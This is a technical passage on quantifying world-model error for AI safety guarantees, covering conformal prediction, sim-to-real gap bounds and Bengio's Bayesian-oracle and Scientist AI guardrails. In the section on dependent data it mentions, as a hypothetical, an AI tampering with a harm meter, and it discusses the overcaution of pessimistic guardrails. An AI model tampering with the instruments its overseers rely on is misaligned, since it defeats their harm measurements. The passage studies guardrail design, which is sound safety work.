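A world model does not reduce these numbers on its own. Showing that the water tank departs from its model on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days takes 30,000 days of observation, or 82 years, which is as long as testing the tank without a model. Testing individual parts is faster. The controller opens the valve four times a day, so the tank stays within its limit if the valve sticks on at most 1 in 40,000 openings. A test bench that opens a valve every ten seconds can complete the 120,000 openings this requires in two weeks, and a stuck valve on the bench causes no flood. The proof then converts the result for the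 valve into a result for the tank. This still requires assuming that a valve on a bench sticks as often as one that has spent three winters in cold water.

### Why whole distributions cost so much more

The simulation lemma needs more than the rate of one bad event. It needs δ, a limit on the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the real one. Suppose the engineers bring the tank to the same state n times, take the same action, and use the frequencies of what follows as their model. If there are k possible outcomes, the Weissman inequality limits the chance that the model's error exceeds δ:

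P(error > δ) ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) × e^(−2nδ²)

For ten outcomes and a confidence level of 95%, this gives n ≈ 5/δ². The two kinds of test compare as follows.

| Target | Trials without a failure | Samples to bound a ten-outcome distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 50,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 500 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

At one sample a second, reaching the last figure would take about 160 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. The engineers would need that many samples for each combination of state and action.

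Sharper inequalities help when the outcome that matters is rare. The Weissman inequality allows for outcomes that occur about half the time, whose frequencies fluctuate most. Bernstein's inequality and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval use the smaller fluctuations of rare outcomes. If "overheated" never occurs in n samples, the upper limit on its probability is again about 3/n, so three billion samples are enough for 10⁻⁹. For a common outcome, an accuracy of 10⁻⁹ would take more than 10¹⁷ samples by any method, because the observed frequency of an outcome with probability one half is typically off by 0.5/√n.

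A safety proof seldom needs the probabilities of common outcomes that precisely. In the three-state model of the chemical tank, if the highest probability that a warm tank becomes hot rises from 20% to 21%, the three-hour bound on overheating rises only from 0.42% to 0.44%. The simulation lemma would add one percentage point to the bound for each step at which that error could occur, because under the lemma every difference between model and reality counts as possible harm. The practical methods all need fewer samples because they measure something narrower than the whole distribution.

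### Learning an interval model and then verifying it

One approach is to learn only the intervals of an interval Markov model and have the verifier use the worst case within them. Peper, Miao and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). The vehicle starts in one corner of a 12-by-12 area and must come within 2 units of a goal near the opposite corner in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting two barriers. It receives its own position but only noisy estimates of the goal's position.

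The researchers already had the control rule and the equations of motion, so they had to learn only the errors in the estimates. They divided the area into 576 squares and collected 200 estimates in each. For each square, they rounded the estimates, counted how often each value occurred, and put a Clopper–Pearson interval around its frequency. PRISM, a standard model checker, then calculated the lowest probability of success consistent with these intervals.

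Starting from the far corner, the proved probability of success was at least 69%, at a stated confidence level of 95%. The vehicle never failed in four sets of 1,000 test runs, so the true failure rate was probably well below 1%, while the proof ruled out only rates above 31%. Much of this gap came from the grid. Making the squares 1 unit wide instead of 0.75 cut the proved probability from 69.5% to 3.6%. Smaller squares give better bounds, but each cell needs its own samples, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. A problem with ten variables, each divided as finely as these two, would have about 60 trillion cells.

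The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent, that they come from the environment in which the vehicle will operate, and that the equations of motion are right. The published algorithm divides the permitted 5% error among the possible estimates within one square but not among the squares, so the 95% applies to each square separately. It does not extend to the model checker's result, which relies on all 576 squares at once. Dividing the 5% among the squares as well would fix this and widen the intervals only modestly, because their width grows slowly as the confidence level rises.

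Outcomes that never occur in the samples are harder to handle. The algorithm gives intervals only to outcomes that appear in the data, yet an outcome with a probability of 1% has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 samples. A cautious modeller would give every unseen outcome an interval from zero to a small multiple of 1/n, where n is the number of samples. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* shows that such intervals make verification harder when the specification concerns behaviour over unlimited time. Verification then resembles a game against an adversary who may remove a transition altogether, and it needs more specialised algorithms.

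### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin around a model's predictions without estimating the probability of any outcome. Suppose the engineers record the fastest warming rate in each of 99 batches, and the 95th lowest is 2.6 degrees a minute. If the next batch is no different in kind from the others, its fastest warming rate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it exceeds 2.6 degrees a minute is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of warming rates. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the engineers would have to run 9,999 batches and use the highest rate they recorded.

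The same method works for a world model if the engineers rank its errors. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) apply it to neural networks that predict how a drone or a car will move. They score each test run by its largest weighted error, so that one threshold covers the whole run. Adding up a separate chance of error for every step would also be sound, but the resulting bound would often be too cautious to use.

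*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete version of the method and tests what happens when conditions change. The inputs are recorded runs of a system, the set of allowed starting states and the set of allowed commands. The method fits a linear model to half of the runs. It then uses the model to predict each run in the other half from its true starting state and commands, and records the largest error for each run. Next, it computes every state the model can reach under any allowed commands and widens this set by a threshold taken from the recorded errors. The resulting set should contain the whole of a new run with a probability of at least 95%, and a verifier can check whether it includes any dangerous states.

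Huang and colleagues also correct a weakness of ordinary conformal prediction. Its 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but they have only one. With 100 calibration runs, the true coverage falls below 95% for nearly half of the possible sets. Using the second-largest error as the threshold, instead of the fifth-largest, reduces this to fewer than 1 set in 20. In 1,000 repetitions on a simulated system with five variables, coverage fell below the target 44.2% of the time with the ordinary method and 3.7% of the time with the corrected one.

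The more important experiment tested a change of controller. Engineers often collect data with one controller then verify another, and a controller that optimises performance tends to push a system towards its limits. Huang and colleagues started new runs at the corners of the allowed region and applied commands chosen to drive the system as far as possible from its usual path. Coverage fell to 66.7% and 11.3% for two simpler methods, which had been calibrated on the states the system reached rather than on the model's errors. The new method's sets still contained essentially every run.

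It held up because the random disturbances did not depend on the controller, and because the system really was linear, so the fitted model was nearly right. A formal guarantee for a new controller needs more than this. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds if engineers widen the set further, by twice the largest effect that the fitted model's error can have for any allowed start and command. They leave estimating a bound on that effect to future work, so the method does not supply everything the guarantee needs.

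Conformal sets also don't limit how far the remaining 5% of runs can fall outside them. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set can contain a future run with the stated probability and still be far from the set of everything the system can do. Covering everything can require much larger sets, though. Huang and colleagues compared their sets with those from a method that covers every model consistent with the data and a known limit on the disturbances. The other method's sets were 2.6 times larger for one type of disturbance and 47 million times larger for another.

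Researchers have started to calibrate large learned simulators in the same way. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) puts a margin around the predictions of a neural world model that works on compressed descriptions of camera images. The method measures error by comparing the model's prediction with the compressed description of the next observation. If the compression leaves out a forklift in a warehouse corridor, the forklift adds nothing to the measured error, so the margin can be accurate for the compressed descriptions even when a collision is about to happen.

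### Adding the gap between simulation and reality

Roboticists often measure model error as a distance. If a simulated robot always stays at least 30 centimetres from every obstacle, and the real robot is never more than 10 centimetres from where the simulation puts it, then the real robot stays at least 20 centimetres from every obstacle. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses this method for a four-legged robot. It combines a lower bound on safety in simulation with a measured gap between the simulator and the hardware.

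Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, built the gap between simulation and reality into the simulation and tested the result on real robots. They modeled both a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one as a point that moves forward and turns. To measure the gap, they sent the wheeled robot to a random place, gave it a random command and compared its movement over one time step with the model's prediction. The largest discrepancy in 600 measurements was 0.198, in a unit that combines position and heading. By the rule for runs of successes, we can be 95% confident that a new measurement drawn in the same way has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding this figure.

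They then added a random disturbance of up to that size to every step of the simulation and adjusted the controller until it succeeded in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. On the hardware, without further tuning, the wheeled robot completed 40 of 40 randomised runs and the four-legged robot 10 of 10. Such evidence from real machines is rare and welcome, but the hardware runs alone would support only upper bounds on the failure rate of about 7% for the wheeled robot and 26% for the four-legged one.

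The guarantee is also limited because the 0.5% applies to only one time step. A run can last 200 steps, and 200 × 0.5% is 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run of that length. Real errors may also be harsher than the simulation's random disturbances, which push the robot one way and then another and largely cancel out. A worn wheel, for example, pulls the same way at every step.

A newer method lets the gap vary with the robot's position and command. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap compared a three-equation model of a wheeled robot with Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator. For each command at each position on a grid, they ran the simulator 1,000 times, averaged the results and recorded how far the average lay from the model's prediction. They fitted a function that lies above all these gaps,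 and added allowances for sampling error and for positions between the grid points. They then used a design program to produce a controller that tolerates any gap up to the function's value.

A controller from their earlier method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new one collided in none. Treated as ordinary test data, that result puts the collision rate from this one starting point below about 0.3%. The theorem itself gives a 95.95% safety guarantee, and only for the average path, which can pass safely between two obstacles that individual runs hit. The underlying inequality also covers only one position and command at a time, but the controller relies on the gap function everywhere it goes.

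The experiment uses the Gazebo simulator in place of the real world. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that Gazebo is close to reality and leave measurements on real robots to future work, so their result bounds the difference between two models. That bound is useful if someone has already checked the better model, but the total error also includes the difference between that model and the world.

### The theorem of He and colleagues

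He and colleagues combine these kinds of error in one inequality. They want to prove that the failure rate of an *embodied* AI system, one that controls a machine such as a car or a robot, is below a chosen limit. Developers simulate many scenarios and count the failures. The theorem then states:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error

The sampling error arises because developers simulate only a finite number of scenarios. The system error arises because the simulated machine behaves differently from the real one. The environment error is

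| Σ f(x) × (p(x) − p̂(x)) |

where x runs over all scenarios, f(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the scenario's real probability and p̂(x) is its probability in the modelled environment. (He and colleagues write an integral, because scenarios vary continuously.)

The proof adds and subtracts the same quantities and replaces each difference by its absolute value, so the inequality holds for any model of the environment, even a very inaccurate one. The environment error is the difference between the system's failure rate in the real environment and its failure rate in the modelled one. Computing it exactly would require the real failure rate, which is the number the developers set out to bound. The theorem is correct and usefully separates the errors, but it gives no numerical bound until somebody bounds the environment error with other evidence.

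Suppose storms always flood the water tank and nothing else does. Storms come on 1 day in 1,000, but in the model they come on 1 day in 10,000. The failure rate in the model is 1 in 10,000 and the environment error is 9 in 10,000, which add up to the true rate of 1 in 1,000. An engineer would need to know how often storms come to calculate the environment error.

He and colleagues suggest *density ratio estimation* for this step. The density ratio of a scenario is its real probability divided by its modelled probability, which is 10 for a stormy day. Developers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell recorded scenarios from simulated ones. If the classifier confidently labels a scenario as recorded, that scenario is more common in reality than in the model. Developers can then use the ratios to reweight the simulated failures and calculate the environment error.

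The proposal assumes that the recordings contain enough of the scenarios in which the system fails. A year of weather records has a 69% chance of containing no storm, and a classifier trained on such a year cannot learn that storms are ten times as common in reality as in the model. A scenario that the model cannot generate has no finite ratio, so reweighting simulated scenarios cannot account for it. He and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is hard to quantify because distributions over scenarios are irregular and have many dimensions. Their paper is a roadmap and does not carry out the estimation, and nobody else has done so.

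They also propose proving formally that the system never fails in some large region of scenarios, so that only the rest have to be handled statistically. Their second theorem shows that this reduces only the sampling error. The system error and the environment error stay the same, because scenarios in which the system never fails contributed nothing to them.

Finally, the proposal depends on a stationary environment. He and colleagues expect most features to be stationary over long periods, so that developers need to update the model only occasionally. They assume that developers can learn how surrounding drivers behave from ordinary traffic data, with parameters that do not depend on the self-driving car. This assumption fails in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of drivers who adapt to self-driving cars. For features that do respond to the AI system, He and colleagues use a reasonable worst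 case, which requires somebody to decide what counts as reasonable.

### A confidence level is not a probability that the model is right

In the statement that a failure rate is "below 5%, at a confidence level of 95%", the confidence level describes the procedure used to set the limit. If engineers use that procedure on many systems, and its assumptions hold, it gives a false limit at most 5% of the time. The confidence level is not the probability that a particular system's failure rate is below 5%, and it does not give the share of passing systems that are safe.

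Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 valve designs, each with 59 openings, and approves those that do not stick during the test. Of these designs, 100 never stick, and the other 900 stick on 5.1% of openings. A bad design has a 4.6% chance of passing, so about 41 of them pass, along with all 100 good ones. About 29% of the approved designs therefore have a failure rate above the 5% limit, even though the laboratory ran the test correctly. If 900 designs had been good and 100 bad, the share would have been 0.5%. To convert the confidence level into the probability that an approved design meets the limit, the laboratory needs to know how common good designs were before the test, and the test data do not contain that information.

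Peper and colleagues report both kinds of number for their vehicle. After building the intervals, they collected new data and calculated a Bayesian probability that the intervals contain the true frequencies. In ten environments where they had shifted the estimates enough to cut the success rate to about 50% or less, this probability was zero for the typical square, so the check detected large changes very well. In the environment that the model came from, the probability for the typical square was between 65% and 78%. These figures are lower than the confidence level but don't contradict it, because they depend on the amount of new data in each square and on what the researchers assumed before seeing it.

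For the same reason, engineers can't add 5% to the proved bound to allow for a misleading sample. If someone did treat the 5% as a credence, it would be far larger than a limit of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can instead raise the confidence level from 95% to 99.99%, at which point bad luck in the sample is no longer the main worry. This only about triples the number of trials needed for a given limit, from 30,000 to 92,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

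### What the samples take for granted

In the 3/N rule, N is the number of independent trials, which can be much smaller than the number of trials in a logbook. Suppose the engineers record 120,000 openings by opening 12 valves 10,000 times each, and all 12 valves come from one production batch. If 1 batch in 50 has a faulty seal, the test has a 98% chance of missing the fault. The whole test provides only one observation of how batches differ. The same limit applies to 30,000 days of driving in one city or a million runs of one simulator.

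Careful experimental design can reduce the dependence between measurements. Akella and colleagues let the robot move under a random command for a while after each measurement, so that the next one would start somewhere effectively unrelated. They argue that this made their measurements close to independent, but they expect designing such sampling schemes to be a large part of future work, because every machine will need its own. An electricity grid cannot be put into random states for testing the way a laboratory robot can.

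Every method in this section also assumes that the future resembles the tests. Statisticians can correct for a change if they know its density ratios, as one version of conformal prediction does, but He and colleagues would have to estimate those ratios. Engineers also cannot simply measure how often the environment changes. To show with 95% confidence that harmful changes occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, they would need about 30,000 days without one, and they would have to assume that changes are not becoming more frequent. A powerful AI system makes it harder to defend the assumption that the future resembles the tests, because its actions change the environment and a plan it has searched for is not a random draw from the plans people tested.

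The risk that the engineers can defend therefore has four parts:

P(harm) ≤ p + ε + c + q

Here p is the proved bound, and ε is the measured limit on how often reality falls outside the set of models. The term c is the credence that the sample was misleading, and q is the credence that real operation will differ from the tests in a way that matters. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the supplier of the chemical will change its recipe next year, then q is at least 1%, however many batches of the old recipe the engineer has tested.

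## Bayesian probabilities over rival world models

To calculate the probability that a particular valve is good from its test results, engineers need the *prior* probability, which is how probable this was before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rescaled figures are the *posterior* probabilities.

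For example, a warehouse holds equal numbers of valves from two makers. One maker's valves stick once in 1,000 openings and the other's once in 100. An engineer picks a valve at random and opens it 1,000 times on a test bench, freeing it if it sticks. It sticks once. That result is about 844 times as probable for a valve from the better maker:

(0.001 / 0.01) × (0.999 / 0.99)⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 844

The two makers were equally likely beforehand, so the posterior probability that the valve is one of the worse ones is 1 in 845, or 0.12%.

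An engineer whose world model assumes the better maker can put this 0.12% directly into the bound p + P(model wrong). The calculation also relies on two facts that the test did not provide, that one of these two makers made the valve and that the warehouse held equal numbers from each. Someone could get the prior for the valve by counting the warehouse's stock, but no such count exists for rival models of a power grid, so their prior is a credence, perhaps one taken from experts.

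### The cautious scientist

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed in early 2024 to build AI guardrails on this kind of inference. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he argued that ordinary training settles on one explanation that fits the data and ignores others that fit equally well. An AI system trained this way can be confidently wrong about an action that kills people. Even unlimited observation may not help, because several causal models can predict the same observations but disagree about the effects of an intervention.

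Bengio wanted an AI system to keep all the plausible explanations. Each hypothesis would be a computer program of any length, with a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's prior probability. Data would then eliminate most of the programs. Before acting, the system would check whether any remaining plausible hypothesis predicts major harm, and would reject the action if one did.

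### The theorem for independent data

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the proposal in theorems. It compares the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, where one member is right but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is always at least as high as the right member's. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the theorems balance how pessimistic a theory is against how plausible it is.

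Their theorem for independent data assumes a list of theories, possibly infinite, in which no two theories are the same distribution. The list includes the true theory, τ*, with a prior probability above zero, and the observations are independent draws from τ*. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of τ* tends to 1 as data accumulate, so after some number N of observations it is higher than that of any other theory.

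For a proposed action x and data D, let τ̃ be the theory with the largest value of

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

After N observations,

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D)

In the proof, the product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large for τ̃ as for τ*. Since τ* has the highest posterior, the probability of harm under τ̃ must be at least as high as under τ*.

Here is how the search would treat one proposed action under three theories with illustrative numbers:

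| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 0.77%, the sum of the last column. The pessimistic search selects theory C and reports 50%.

The theorem gives no value for N, and nobody can observe whether the data have passed it. Until they have, the true theory may have too little posterior probability to influence the search. How long this lasts depends on how different the rival theories are. Each observation adds, on average, a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth. This amount is called the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to the rival. For a valve from the better of the two makers, the relative entropy is 0.0067 per opening, which is why 1,000 openings were enough. Telling a valve that sticks once in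 100,000 openings from one that sticks once in 50,000, with odds of 1,000 to 1, takes about 2.25 million openings, or 260 days on a bench that opens a valve every ten seconds.

### The theorem for dependent data

Observations of a working AI system are not independent, because the system's actions depend on what it has already observed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a second set of results, in which each theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The true theory still needs a prior above zero, but its posterior no longer has to approach 1.

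However, the posterior of the true theory is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ, because 1 divided by this posterior never rises on average when the true theory generates the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this reciprocal to a share price. If the price had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever growing a thousandfold, investors could make money on average by buying the share and waiting, which is impossible for a price that never rises on average.

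The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If

α < δ × P(τ*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the kept set contains the true theory at every moment. The highest probability of harm in the set is then an upper bound on the real one, for every action. In the table above, α = 5% keeps A and B and gives a bound of 2%, while α = 0.5% keeps all three and gives 50%.

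Data about harm come from instruments, so one theory might define harm as the water rising above 10 and another as the meter reading above 10. While the meter works, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If the meter breaks, the readings support the theory about readings. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that a small enough α probably keeps both theories in the set until the first failure. If the theory about water also counts tampering with the meter as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

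### The cost of a small prior

Suppose people accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that the guarantee fails, and the true theory has a prior of one in a million. Then α must be below 10⁻¹⁰, and the guardrail must consider any theory with more than a ten-billionth of the posterior. Under Bengio's prior over programs, a true theory of only 1,000 bits, the length of a short text message, has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so α must be below about 10⁻³⁰⁵.

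Data can make up for much of this, because evidence against a wrong theory grows exponentially with the number of observations. Suppose a valve sticks once in 1,000 openings, and a rival theory that it sticks once in 100 starts out as likely as the true one. The rival's probability falls below 10⁻¹⁰ after about 3,400 openings and below 10⁻³⁰⁵ after about 104,000.

But no amount of data rules out a theory that has so far made the same predictions as the true one. For example, "The valve works normally until next Tuesday, when opening it floods the valley" fits every past observation. If this theory takes 30 more bits to write than the true one, its posterior stays at about a billionth of the true theory's. That is enough to include it in the set at both values of α, so the guardrail forbids opening the valve on Tuesday. Engineers could raise α to exclude such theories, but they would then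 lose the guarantee if the true theory had a very small prior.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the AI system. A more basic problem is that the guarantee fails with probability of about α / P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory. Nobody knows this prior without knowing which theory is true, so nobody can check whether a chosen α is small enough.

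### A test with exploding rewards

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game in which they did know the prior. A player chooses among ten actions, each described by ten features that are present or absent. An action's reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The player favours actions with high expected rewards, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 25 moves. The guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit C.

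In 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail that knew the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions when C was small. At C = 10%, explosions were common even though the guardrail's estimates were correct. Twenty-five moves with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the risk for a whole game below 1 in 10,000, C would have to be about 4 in a million.

A guardrail that averaged over the posterior prevented every explosion when C was small but allowed many when C was larger. The pessimistic guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action when α was near 0, giving few explosions but little reward, and rejected so few when α was near 1 that explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The extra caution brought no clear practical advantage in this game, although averaging has no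 comparable guarantee.

The theorem guarantees that the pessimistic estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α reaches 1 in 1,024. In practice, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But this success rate is misleading because, when α was large, most of the correct bounds were for safer actions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

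The hidden list was always one of the 1,024 that the guardrail considered. The experiment therefore tests how the method performs when its main premise is true.

### When the true theory is missing

Return to the test bench, with two hypotheses about a valve: it sticks on 0.001 of openings or on 0.01. The real rate is 0.003, because a third maker supplied this one. In 10,000 openings, the valve sticks about 30 times. The expected logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.001 is

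10,000 × [0.003 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.997 × ln(0.999/0.99)] ≈ 21

The odds are about 1.5 billion to one in favour of the lower rate. An engineer who started 1,000 to 1 in favour of the higher rate would still end up more than a million to one against it. The posterior probability that the valve sticks on 0.001 of openings is almost exactly 1, but the real rate is three times as high.

The pessimistic search does not help, because it selects 0.001. The higher rate predicts ten times as much harm but has less than a billionth of the posterior probability. The set-based guardrail would keep the higher rate only if α were below a billionth, or below a billionth of a billionth after another 10,000 openings.

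Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. Under fairly mild conditions, if none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. In the valve example, it concentrates on 0.001 if the real rate is below about 0.0039, and on 0.01 if the rate is higher. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that their convergence result extends to this case, with the nearest theories in place of the true one. The inequality for harm then limits the probability of harm under the nearest theory, so the real probability can be higher.

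If two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. With biases of 60%, a typical run of 10,000 tosses has about 100 more of one side than the other. That gives odds of around 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for one hypothesis over the other. With more tosses, the posterior eventually favours the other just as strongly, and it keeps switching forever.

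The "nearest" model is also judged on all the data, most of which have nothing to do with harm. For example, two faulty models might describe a tank that floods in 1 hour out of 10,000. The first gets this rate right but predicts ordinary water levels slightly worse, so its log odds fall by an average of 0.01 an hour. The second puts the chance of a flood in any hour at 1 in a million. This mistake lowers its log odds by an average of only 0.00036 an hour, so after 1,000 hours the posterior favours it by about 15,000 to 1, even though it understates the chance of a flood a hundredfold.

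### A longer list of theories

In the valve example, an engineer could consider more failure rates. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 30 failures in 10,000 openings give a posterior mean of 0.0031, close to the true rate. This works because the engineer had the wrong value for a parameter. If the valve corrodes, no constant rate is right, and the engineer would also need to consider theories of corrosion.

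In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to a prior that includes every computer program and favours short ones. He later proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if any program can compute them. However, the prior cannot be computed, because weighing a program requires knowing what it outputs, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will ever output anything. Practical approximations limit the length and running time of the programs they consider, so they may exclude the true theory of a river or a city's drivers.

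A program that is nearly right can still predict well, but an engineer who relies on it needs a bound on its error, which the posterior does not provide.

### Reserving probability for "none of these"

Another response is to reserve some prior probability, say 1%, for the possibility that every listed theory is wrong. But "none of these" does not specify a probability for the data or for harm. Bayes' rule therefore cannot update the 1%, which remains whatever value people chose, and a cautious engineer has to assume that harm is certain if every listed theory is wrong, as in the bound p + P(model wrong).

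People can make the reserved hypothesis testable by specifying what it claims. For example, the 1% could stand for "the valve has some other constant failure rate", spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the remaining 99% divided equally between the two listed rates. After 30 failures in 10,000 openings, the reserved hypothesis has a posterior of about 92%, making it more probable than both listed rates combined. But it now covers only constant failure rates, not corrosion or anything else that nobody listed.

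### Checking the winning theory against the data

Statisticians also use *posterior predictive checks*, in which they simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look unusual by comparison. If a valve sticks on 0.001 of openings, it should fail about 10 times in 10,000, and the chance of 30 or more failures is about 1 in 4 million. Seeing that many failures would expose the mistake even though the posterior is almost certain of the wrong rate, so the check is a useful addition to any Bayesian guarantee.

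Checking a model against observed results is much less useful for very rare failures. If the model's failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the real one is 3 in 100,000, there is a 74% chance that 10,000 openings will produce no failures, and a clean record would be normal under either rate. A wrong model can also pass every check that people thought to run. Passing does not give a probability that the model is right, because calculating one would again require a prior and a list of alternatives.

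### The discrepancy term

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to include the model's error in the statistical analysis. In slightly simplified form, they wrote each measurement as

measurement = model(x, θ) + d(x) + noise

where x is the conditions, θ is the model's unknown parameters and d(x) is the *discrepancy*, the difference between reality and the model at its best parameter values. Their prior for d is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that usually makes nearby conditions have similar errors. Measurements then update θ and d together.

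For example, if the water in a tank keeps rising faster than the model predicts, the analysis corrects the forecast and widens its margin of error. This estimates model error from data, and it works best under conditions similar to those already measured. Under other conditions, the error term d returns to its prior, so the margin reflects people's assumptions about the size of the error.

θ and d may also be hard to tell apart from the data. Suppose the model assumes an inflow of 1 unit an hour, but the level rises by 1.1 units an hour during a wet week. The pipe may deliver 1.1 units, or it may deliver 1 and rain may add the rest. Both explanations fit the measurements, but they give different forecasts for a dry week.

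Small probabilities depend even more on the prior. Suppose the model predicts a highest water level of 8, flooding starts at 10, and past discrepancies have typically been about 0.2. A flood requires a discrepancy ten times the typical size. If discrepancies follow a bell curve, the probability is less than 1 in 10²³. If they follow a curve of similar width with heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it is about 1 in 1,000. A few dozen ordinary measurements could hardly distinguish the two curves, but only the bell curve would meet a probability limit of 1 in 10,000.

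### Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its main project, Scientist AI, develops the cautious scientist into a system that predicts the world without goals of its own. Scientist AI was still being built in November 2026.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. A neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish facts, such as measurements, from people's claims. For example, the record "the valve maker said that the valve never sticks" is true even if the valve sticks, and the Predictor has to infer whether the maker was right. Developers never reward the Predictor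 for what happens after it answers, so that it does not learn to steer events.

A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, compared with withholding it, would raise the *log-odds* of harm. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A rise of 0.69 doubles the odds, whether from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 or from 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion. Capping this rise therefore limits the system's relative contribution to the risk, but not the total risk.

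The guardrail uses the Predictor's overall estimate, which approximates an average over theories, whereas the 2024 guardrails searched for the most pessimistic plausible theory. In the earlier table, this guardrail would use 0.77% instead of 50%. This avoids much of the overcaution but loses the protection that the search gave when an unlikely theory was true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a compromise in which the guardrail acts on the upper end of a range of harm estimates and can allow an answer, block it, or defer the decision.

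The 2026 theorem addresses the danger that training produces a Predictor that misjudges harm in a coordinated way:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many matching mistakes. In their example, a guardrail must misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative. It should carry little weight, because a single flaw in how a network represents harm could cause all the mistakes together. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed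 directly. Red teams could show that a claimed value of R is too low by finding dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that the value is high enough.

Even if C × R were known, it would not measure world-model error, because the theorem defines a dangerous Predictor by its expected harm under the posterior. If the data contain no sign that batches of a chemical can be contaminated, the posterior may give contamination almost no weight. A Predictor that copies this mistake perfectly counts as safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether the posterior gives enough weight to the relevant hazards, and they assume that a perfect copy of the posterior would be safe enough behind the guardrail.

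The 2026 theorem also keeps the premise that some model under consideration is correct. The argument for this premise is that the theorem's language of causal models can express every known scientific theory, because it includes computer code of any length. That is a good reason to expect the language to contain excellent approximations, but a weaker reason to expect it to contain an exactly correct model of everything the system might affect, including the people who use it. The 2024 paper expressed hope that future work on partial theories would remove the need for a single model that is right about everything, but the 2026 theorem does not remove it.

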